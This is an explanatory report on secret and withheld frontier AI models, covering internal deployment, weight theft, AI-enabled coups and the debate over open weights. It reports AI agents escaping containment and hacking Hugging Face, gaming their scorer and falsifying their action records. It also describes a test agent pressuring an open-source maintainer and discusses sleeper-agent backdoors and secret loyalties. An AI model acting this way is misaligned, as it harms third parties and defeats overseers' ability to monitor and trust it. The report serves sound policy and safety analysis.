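# Secret and withheld AI capabilities: how they spread, the risks of later use, and what disclosure could do

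## How an AI model can exist, and be used, before the public sees it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some models never go on sale, and most people first hear of the others on the day they do. By then the company has usually had the model for months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). During those months the company's staff use the model, outside testers may examine it, and a government may get a briefing.

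A model is unreleased if people outside the developer cannot use it, whether or not they have heard of it. If the developer has also kept the model's existence or abilities secret, the model is undisclosed. A model can be unreleased but disclosed. In the summer of 2025, for example, the public knew that OpenAI had a model with gold-medal results in the leading mathematics competition for school students, and that OpenAI would not release it for months.

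### What the weights are

An AI model contains a very large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with billions or trillions of examples. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

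All that money pays for what is essentially a single computer file containing the model's weights, the numbers found during training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, treats obtaining this file as equivalent to having trained the model. Finding the weights was the expensive part, and someone who copies the file doesn't have to repeat it. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

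To use the file, someone has to load the weights into the memory of AI chips and run calculations for every fragment of text the model produces. A terabyte of weights typically takes up several chips, so even one working copy needs substantial equipment, and ten thousand copies running around the clock need a data centre. Newer models need even more computation because they work through long intermediate steps before they answer. A thief with modest hardware could therefore gain the capability at once but be unable to use it on a large scale. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes RAND researchers as saying that stolen weights would give full use of a model in some cases, but not all.

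### One model's path from training to release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because the company documented it at length without putting it on general sale. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests.

During training, only the developer's staff can use a model, and often only they know it exists. The risk of theft begins at this stage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, notes that building a model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to the weights. There can also be several versions to steal. Anthropic saved snapshots of Mythos Preview during training and had a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. An unreleased model can also breach its developer's security controls. OpenAI stopped training and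 evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after an internal research model broke out of its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), which summarised a company statement.

Testing begins before training ends, and it gives the first outsiders access to the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks involving cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. A few officials and specialists may therefore know a model well before the public has heard of it. Anthropic also privately warned senior US officials that the model would make massive cyberattacks more likely in 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech Knows New AI Models Ripe For Cyberattacks*, which relayed an Axios story of 29 March. Testing is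 also risky because a model that can act on computers may act on ones outside the test. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress describes a cybersecurity test of a later model, Mythos 5, by the UK's AI Security Institute. During the test, according to the letter, an agent running on the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge of it.

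The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Anthropic took this step with an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. This was Anthropic's first such review. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

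A model can start to affect the world at this stage, even if nobody outside the company has seen it. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview worked with more autonomy than any of its earlier models, and estimated that staff productivity rose fourfold on average. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites the fourfold figure. A company's estimate of its own productivity deserves some caution, but even a much smaller gain would give it a reason to use its best model internally first. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warns in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that an employee may misuse the model, or that the model may pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. Internal use can also extend beyond a few trusted engineers.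 Contractors for Anthropic held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered access to selected organisations that maintain important software, only for cybersecurity work. It restricted access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In a restricted release like this, everyone may know about the model, but only the partners can use it. The developer now depends on its partners' security and good faith as well as its own. Anyone who collects enough of the model's answers can also use them to train another model, a process called distillation.

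Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly. A later and stronger model came out in June 2026 in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both described in one system card (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 has filters that detect requests about hacking and route them to an older model, Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A public release therefore need not give the public access to everything a model can do. It does let many people look for ways around the safeguards, although the developer can watch for abuse and cut off access.

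A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up control over it. Anyone can download the file and, with enough chips, run it, and the developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the danger that a thief could publish stolen weights, which would have much the same effect. The theft could happen at any of the earlier stages.

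### Three kinds of delay

Delayed deployment is when someone builds a capability and uses or releases it some time later, and outsiders cannot examine it in the meantime. The term covers three different situations.

A company usually finishes a model and releases it to the public later. It may want time to test the model for safety or to fix problems found in testing.

A company may also use a model for its own ends and never release it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", somewhat stronger than Mythos 5, which its staff used "heavily" for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains. That may be the full explanation, but Stix and colleagues had predicted in 2025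 that companies would keep some of their most capable systems in-house for as long as they used them, because a system that speeds up AI research is more valuable to its owner if competitors do not have it. A company could also use such a model for purposes other than research. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have exploited the software flaws that Mythos Preview found.

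The last case is a state that builds or obtains a capability and uses it when it chooses. *AI Emergency Preparedness* examines a hypothetical planning scenario in which a foreign government steals the weights of a highly capable model from an American developer. Unlike a company, an intelligence service has no customers or investors who give it a reason to announce what it has built, and most of the capability's value to it may depend on surprise.

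Outsiders cannot always tell whether a company has postponed a model or abandoned it. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the Otago Daily Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, OpenAI described the decision as a postponement to allow more time for its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). By then the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

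In all three cases, an idle capability stays available. Suppose a company finishes a model in March that can break into the control software of water utilities. The directors are alarmed, so they forbid all use of it but leave the file on a server. Eighteen months later the company changes hands, and the new owner loads the file onto rented chips in an afternoon, with no further training needed. The model can still break into the utilities' software unless they have repaired it, and they had no special reason to hurry because nobody had told them about the danger. METR makes the same point about theft. A company that stops using a model ends the risks that come from use, but somebody can steal the weights as long as the company holds them. The advantage does shrink over time as defenders fix flaws and rivals catch up. Deleting every copy would end the risk, if anyone outside could confirm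 that the company had done it.

### What exactly is secret

A developer can conceal that a model exists, what it can do, what people use it for, or how to make it (the data, methods and design), and can disclose some of these without the others. Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 revealed that the model existed and gave a general idea of its abilities and uses, but not how it was made. The card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 200 pages, most of them about the model's abilities and behaviour, yet it describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. People can also learn about a capability from what a model helps produce. Exame reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with help from an unreleased research version of Claude, and that the communities around the proof-checking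 software Lean said they had verified it. Outsiders could check the proof without learning much else about the model.

So a rule can require disclosure of one of the four without the others. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use their models, including to build other models. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose or make public.

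Who receives the information also matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version leaves out. In another case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Rep. Casar's office then complained that the company had still not fully answered his questions about which models and what period those runs covered.

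There are legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and METR, which argues for more openness, concedes that hiding a model's existence or capabilities gives some protection against theft.

### Where opinion divides

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies for good, and whether to go on training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The article summarises *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. The sources are anonymous, and neither company has announced a general halt. However, an Anthropic spokesperson said on the record that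 keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

People outside the companies hold four main positions. One is that secrecy is itself dangerous because it lets a few people gather power and take risks that affect everyone, with no one to check them. Another is that some models are too dangerous to release, so their developers should withhold them and guard the weights closely. Advocates of open release argue that wide access spreads the benefits, lets outsiders find faults and prevents any one company or state from controlling the technology alone. The fourth position is that the government should have classified access to the strongest models, and some control over them, because only a state can defend them against other states.

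Much of the disagreement is about factual questions, such as how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones, how soon a withheld capability leaks or is replicated, and whether a delay gives defenders time to prepare or leaves them unaware that they need to. It also matters how much a company can disclose without revealing how to build its model, and whether one state could detect another's hidden programme.

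## The case against developing advanced AI in secret

People who think secrecy is itself a danger argue that a model can harm the public long before the public can use it. Companies test most products shortly before sale, because the buyer bears most of the risk. METR argued in January 2025 that this works for cars and toys but works poorly for powerful AI, because the danger begins while the model is still inside the company. It compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take precautions long before anyone uses the results. METR wrote that building such a model in secret puts the public at risk without its knowledge or consent.

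Three works from April 2025 develop this case further. Stix and colleagues wrote theirs for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

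These works mostly concern systems that did not exist when the works were published. Fifteen months later, outsiders could test their claims against an incident at OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can act on a computer over many steps, for example by running programs. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another, but they escaped their test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

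OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

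Two months earlier, on 12 May, agents first left messages for one another, and by 26 May one agent had reached the internet, according to Exame's *'Deveríamos ter agido antes', diz OpenAI sobre invasão* (2026). A team at OpenAI noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring system raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the run, according to Cyber Security 360's *OpenAI - Hugging Face* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Engineers rebuilt it and accidentally wiped the message board, without having understood what the agents were doing with it. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

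Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. On 20 July it told Hugging Face whose agents were responsible, and on 21 July it told the public. It published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published theirs.

This is good evidence for METR's claim about harm before release, but weaker evidence against secrecy itself. OpenAI could have announced the research model in April, with all its test scores, and the same agents could still have broken out in July. Secrecy contributed to the harm only if outsiders would have caught something the staff missed.

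### Too few people looking for faults

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Kokotajlo argues that some misaligned models will try to stop people from noticing the fault, and that once a model has wide permissions and is more capable than its overseers, one hidden fault may be enough for a catastrophe. In a secret project, he adds, only a few dozen people look for such faults, and their employer would much rather they found none. He concludes that the most likely result of a secret AGI project is a misaligned system that its owners believe to be safe. He estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. That range is a guess, and it measures the number of people and hours spent looking for faults rather than the number of faults found.

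Stix and colleagues describe how such a fault could develop. Suppose a company tells a model to improve AI research, and the model cuts the cost of training to a third. The developers are impressed and give it more authority, but ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down. Whenever it evades a check and produces a better result, the process that rewards good results also rewards the evasion. After many rounds the model may evade oversight habitually, and because it helps to build its successors, it may pass the habit on to them. In 2025 there was little evidence for this. Researchers had seen some clumsy scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own, but only in controlled experiments.

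The Hugging Face agents behaved somewhat like this. They worked around the company's controls to reach a narrow goal, but the investigators found no sign of a larger plan. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

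The incident also bears on Stix and colleagues' speculation that companies would run internal models with fewer safeguards than public ones. They expected this because safeguards often reduce performance and a company has less reputation to lose when only its own staff use the model. OpenAI's technical report states that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe, so the company was monitoring its most capable research model less closely than those products.

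More people might have caught the problem sooner. OpenAI conceded that some early signs should have brought a faster response, and three outsiders with six days on the premises produced the most detailed public account of the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI's staff did see the signs and misjudged them, and an outsider looking at the same alarm in June might have done the same. There was also far too much material for anyone to read, so the investigators had AI models analyse the transcripts. Wijk said that this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Adding a thousand researchers would therefore help less than expected if they relied on the same tools.

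A company can also bring in more people without telling the public anything, by inviting inspectors who promise confidentiality. Kokotajlo's premises therefore support independent inspection more strongly than they support publicity. But the company then sets the terms. OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to one week in July and kept the right to remove non-public information, though the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training. Yet The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks one of the main things an investigation should establish is whether particular training runs taught the agents to behave this way.

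### A lead that nobody outside can see

A company that uses a model to build the next one faster could pull ahead, and outsiders might not notice. Until now, outsiders have been able to watch for new data centres and large chip purchases, but Stix and colleagues argue that a company could make rapid progress through better software alone, on hardware it already owns. If rivals cannot use the model and regulators do not know about it, nothing prompts either to respond until the lead is very large.

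Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with a short calculation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computation developers need to train a model to a given standard, and it has been improving by a factor of about 3 a year. Suppose an internal model raises that factor to 9. The company would then make a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^½ = 3. This doubles the speed of progress, since two normal years (3 × 3) fit into one, although Stix and colleagues call it a tripling of the rate. Tripling the speed would require a factor of 27 a year, and a normal year's progress would then take four months.

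Suppose two companies are level in January, and one then doubles its speed with a model it keeps to itself. By the following January it has made two years' progress while the other has made one, so its lead is twelve months. If the second company has a similar secret model, there is no lead. If the first company sells access to its model, the second can use it too and the lead shrinks. The argument therefore depends on one company having both a large speed-up and no close rival.

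That combination may be unlikely. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects AI research to accelerate gradually, with many competitors, and doubts that one isolated developer would make a sudden jump. The calculation also applies the speed-up to all research, but a model that writes code faster will help much less if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips.

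Commercial pressure also works against a long secret lead. Frontier models are expensive, and a company that keeps its best one off the market loses sales to competitors. The record that Stix and colleagues assembled partly supports this objection, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months and then sold it. Commercial pressure gets most models released eventually, but it does not guarantee the release of any particular one. Stix and colleagues still expect companies to keep models that speed up research to themselves, and some companies already behave this way. Safe Superintelligence, founded to build safe superintelligence as its only product, has no declared plan to sell anything before then, and Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2.

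One drawback of publicity is that it helps rivals, and Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for this reason. He feared that announcing progress would set off a race, and that whoever cut the most corners on safety would win it. He now thinks that rivals are already going about as fast as they can, and that the Chinese government will learn the essentials by spying whether or not the American public knows them. He cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, which the Soviet Union found out about even though it was kept secret from Congress.

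In the discussion under *Training AGI in Secret*, one commenter found a gap in this comparison. American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so a domestic rival could learn a lot from published scores, access to the model and employees' remarks. It would learn which line of research works and could use that to raise money. Another participant answered that the real question is whether companies spend less on safety when their rivals are closer behind. Nobody in the exchange had evidence either way. Information that helps rivals catch up increases the danger of a tighter race but reduces the danger that one company ends up far ahead of everyone. Kokotajlo's compromise is to keep the weights private but publish what the model can do, along with the reasons for thinking it safe.

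### Exclusive access and political power

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that advanced AI will remove this safeguard by doing the work of soldiers and officials. Whoever controls the AI systems could then take power without other people's cooperation, and a secret project puts that control in very few hands. No army or ministry can yet run on AI alone, so the argument is about future systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways such a takeover could happen, and secrecy matters more to some than to others.

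A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. He could do much of this openly, through ordinary purchasing. Telling the public which models exist would do little to stop him. Rules about whose orders a military system may follow, and which orders it must refuse, would do more.

Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve its users. For example, a military robot could pass its security tests and later carry out a coup. Researchers have already built models with hidden behaviour on a small scale. AI Frontiers describes a 2024 experiment in which "sleeper agent" models passed safety tests and misbehaved only under specific conditions. A model that helps to train its successors might pass a hidden loyalty on to them.

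In a much cruder case from 2025, hidden instructions temporarily told Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The public could find out because people could question the chatbot. If the model had been internal, only colleagues who had access and thought to look could have found the instructions.

A few people could also gain exclusive use of superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. These abilities give the most leverage while nobody else has them or has prepared for them, so a hidden internal lead matters more here than in the other two cases. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. The group might ask it for help with a lawsuit, then with a hostile regulator, then with an election, without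 having started with a plot. Kokotajlo similarly argues that people who made reckless decisions on the way to AGI may fear prosecution if they give up power, and may ask their AI how to avoid it.

Employees might object to a secret AGI project or leak it, but Kokotajlo thinks it would be harder to expose than past projects. Google's staff protested against Maven, a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and leaks exposed Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. He expects AGI companies to divide staff into closed groups and use AI for work that once needed many people, so fewer employees would know enough to object or leak. He also expects company leaders to bring in the White House early. A president who already knows about the project, and wants to keep it from China, may treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

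The Hugging Face incident adds a reason to doubt that AI systems would refuse. A conspiracy of 700 people is fragile because any member may have second thoughts. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined in, even though, according to Wijk and colleagues, they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent declined. Agents running on the same model have had the same training, so their judgments are not independent of one another. The comparison is limited because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and nobody had asked the agents to help a person seize power.

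Another commenter on *Training AGI in Secret* thinks that power will concentrate even if AI is developed openly. In this view, whoever sets the goals of a superhuman AI holds the power, and publicity only affects whether that is the company or the president, since no reliable method exists for letting humanity as a whole decide. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would make the decisions even under his proposals, but more people would take part in the debate, and he thinks extreme seizures of power would become less likely. His claim holds only if courts, legislators or rival institutions can still act on what they learn.

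A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because he cannot easily rely on people to control it at the same time. If the model has hidden goals, the coup may hand power to the model instead of to him.

### Preparing for something nobody has announced

METR gives a simple example of how people are worse off when they don't know about a capability. Developers of image generators have had versions without safeguards that can produce a realistic photograph of almost any scene. People who know this can be suspicious of photographs, but anyone with access to such a version can fool people who don't.

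Legislators face the same problem, with larger stakes. They cannot fund defences against a capability they have never heard of, or write sensible rules for it. For the past decade, as Stix and colleagues point out, outsiders could follow AI progress by looking at public models and estimate roughly what would come next. If the most important progress moves inside companies, estimates based on public models will be out of date.

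Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay thought that this exaggerates the problem, because progress is fairly predictable. One wrote that if a company were three to nine months ahead, he would guess that its models could handle longer tasks, remember more and make fewer things up. That guess is probably right, but it would not tell a water company which systems to repair or how soon. A government can also easily ignore a general forecast. Another participant suggested that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is coming, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.

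METR does not conclude that companies should announce everything immediately. It compares them to security researchers, who do not publish a software flaw as soon as they find it. For preparation to happen, someone able to act must find out in time, but that may be a regulator or a software supplier rather than the public.

Defenders of present arrangements can point out that the Hugging Face incident came to light without any change to secrecy law. Hugging Face announced the break-in within days, and OpenAI identified its own models less than a week later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, and other AI executives demanded details, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. Five weeks after OpenAI's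 first statement, the public had two long reports. Stix and colleagues had cautioned that dangerous progress inside a company might give outsiders no warning, but this incident gave them a very public one.

But outsiders learned of the incident because another company noticed that the agents had attacked it. From May until early July, OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised messages and internet access while the public heard nothing. OpenAI's own account is the only one the public has for most of that period, and the outside investigators did not check it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, told The Indian Express that he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies can still choose whether to report such incidents.

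## The cases for withholding model weights and for releasing them

Kokotajlo recommends a compromise in which a company publishes everything it knows about a model's abilities but keeps the weights to itself. Supporters of open release think this leaves the company with too much power, because the public would still need its permission to use the model, and it could raise the price, change the rules or withdraw the model. Supporters of withholding answer that nobody can take back published weights if they turn out to be dangerous.

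The dispute intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories for allegedly stealing American research by distillation. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not sign, and published a reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban but disputed some of the letter's claims about safety.

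### From GPT-2 to trusted access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse, according to its paper *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It published a 355-million-weight version in May and the full 1.5-billion-weight model about nine months after the announcement. In the meantime it studied possible harms with outside partners and found little evidence of misuse.

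A sceptic can conclude from this that the danger was imaginary, and OpenAI could answer that the delay did little harm and that nobody knew the result in advance. Neither conclusion helps much with current models, because the worst GPT-2 could do was produce dubious text, while Mythos Preview could break into major operating systems.

A staged release also works only if the developer can keep to its timetable. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

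Today's trusted-access programmes also begin with a small group, but the companies running them may never publish the weights. In 2019 OpenAI was deciding when to publish its model's weights. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic shares its cyber models with vetted organisations but keeps the weights, as The Next Web explains.

### What a developer cannot undo

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later. If it learns after a year that the model is harmless, the public has lost only a year's use of it. But a developer that publishes the weights now can do little if it later learns that the model helps people make weapons. It can ask websites to stop offering the file, but existing copies will still work and people can share them directly, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. This difference is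 a good reason to wait when the possible harm is very large and nobody is sure how likely it is.

The developer also has to judge the model when it is released, but other people may keep improving it for years. They can connect it to better tools or train it further, so a harmless model may become dangerous a year later. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can respond by tightening the filters or switching it off.

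Supporters of release can reply that waiting also does lasting damage. A hospital that spends two years building its systems around one company's closed model may find it very hard to switch. The open letter's signatories want open weights partly for this reason. A government can repair some of that damage later, for example through competition law, but it cannot undo a pandemic. The irreversibility argument is therefore strong for models that could help kill many people and weak for most others. Amodei accepts this limit and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good".

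### Safeguards and the single attacker

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and run separate programs, like the filters on Fable 5, to screen what users ask. Someone who downloads an open model gets only the trained refusals, because the screening programs stay with the developer.

Users can remove the refusals by training the model on examples of harmful requests followed by helpful answers, which adjusts the weights until it answers similar requests in the same way. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that says researchers have shown this is surprisingly easy. The article also describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to check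 the claim, and outsiders can do so because they can download the model too.

Closed models have similar weaknesses. Some developers let customers train their own versions of a closed model, and Kapoor and colleagues note that this can also weaken the safeguards. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cites research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. This finding is weak reassurance because people who misuse a model on their own machines leave no records with the developer, so evidence of misuse would be scarce even if misuse were common.

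For some harms, one malicious user may be enough. Suppose a million people download a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being both willing and able to use it for a mass killing. The chance that there is at least one such person among them is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, even though almost all the users are harmless. Fraud is different because each fraudster adds a limited amount of harm, so the benefits to honest users can easily outweigh the total harm.

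The calculation assumes that the model gives such a person something they could not get elsewhere. If they could already carry out the attack with a textbook and a search engine, publishing the weights makes no difference.

### Non-proliferation

One company's decision to withhold a model protects nobody if thieves can steal it or another group can build its own. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a much broader policy. Their paper on strategy for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, treats dangerous AI somewhat as governments treat nuclear material. The policy has three parts, which Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, summarises:

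- Governments would track advanced chips and restrict where they can go.
- Developers would secure the weights of any model that could help with a catastrophic attack.
- Developers would also add technical safeguards to make their models less useful to attackers.

Each measure covers a gap in the others. Safeguards fail once an attacker has the weights and can retrain the model, and guarding the weights achieves little if the attacker can buy enough chips to train an equivalent. These measures are meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious groups. The paper covers the race between the great powers separately.

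Under this policy, nobody could publish a model that would help a novice make a biological weapon, but developers could still publish most models. However, the policy has to keep working for as long as the capability is dangerous, which could be decades.

Comparisons with nuclear weapons may make restrictions on model weights look easier to enforce than they are. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that enforcing nuclear controls has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was feasible because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is scarce. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium for AI, but millions of people already own chips that can run a small model.

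### The case for open weights

The previous section described the fear that a few people could gain exclusive use of superhuman abilities. Releasing model weights is the most direct remedy, because anybody can then download them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models. Yann LeCun made a similar case when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his argument that a few closed systems would soon control what information people saw, and that this was a greater short-term danger than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open ones.

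Exclusive control matters in ordinary use too. The developer of a closed model alone decides which requests are acceptable, and everyone who builds on the model must accept that decision. Users of an open model can change it. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital doesn't have to send patients' records to an outside company. Open models can also be much cheaper. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% by moving 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones.

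Open weights also let researchers examine the network's internal calculations, switch off safeguards that would interfere with an experiment, and repeat the experiment years later. With a closed model, the company may have retired the version they studied. The signatories of the letter expect many independent teams to find faults that one company would miss. Kokotajlo uses the same reasoning to argue against secret projects.

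These benefits have limits. Kapoor and colleagues caution that the weights do not reveal the training data, so researchers still cannot trace the source of a bias or check whether the model had already seen the test questions. Running thousands of copies also takes a data centre, so a large company still has far more power than a university with the same weights. Releasing one model's weights also doesn't reveal what else a company has. It can publish last year's model while its staff secretly use a much stronger one.

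Open weights give states only part of the independence they want from foreign suppliers. A government that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever China decides, but it still depends on China for the next one. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke describes how a surprise Chinese proposal for export controls alarmed start-ups and research institutions that had come to rely on the country's open models.

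Wider access could also make companies and states race harder. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that more openness would mostly do good in the short term but have complicated effects later. One of his central concerns was a race in which competitors accept greater risks to go faster, which Kokotajlo once feared too. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still be first. If it publishes its weights, its rivals start from the same point, and it may lose the race by spending those six months on tests. Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was more clearly beneficial, and a developer can publish those without publishing the weights.

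Both sides also have money at stake. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, hinted at this when he said the companies missing from the letter were more interesting than those on it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free models undercut it, while Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. OpenAI and Google signed even though they keep their own strongest models closed.

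### Marginal risk

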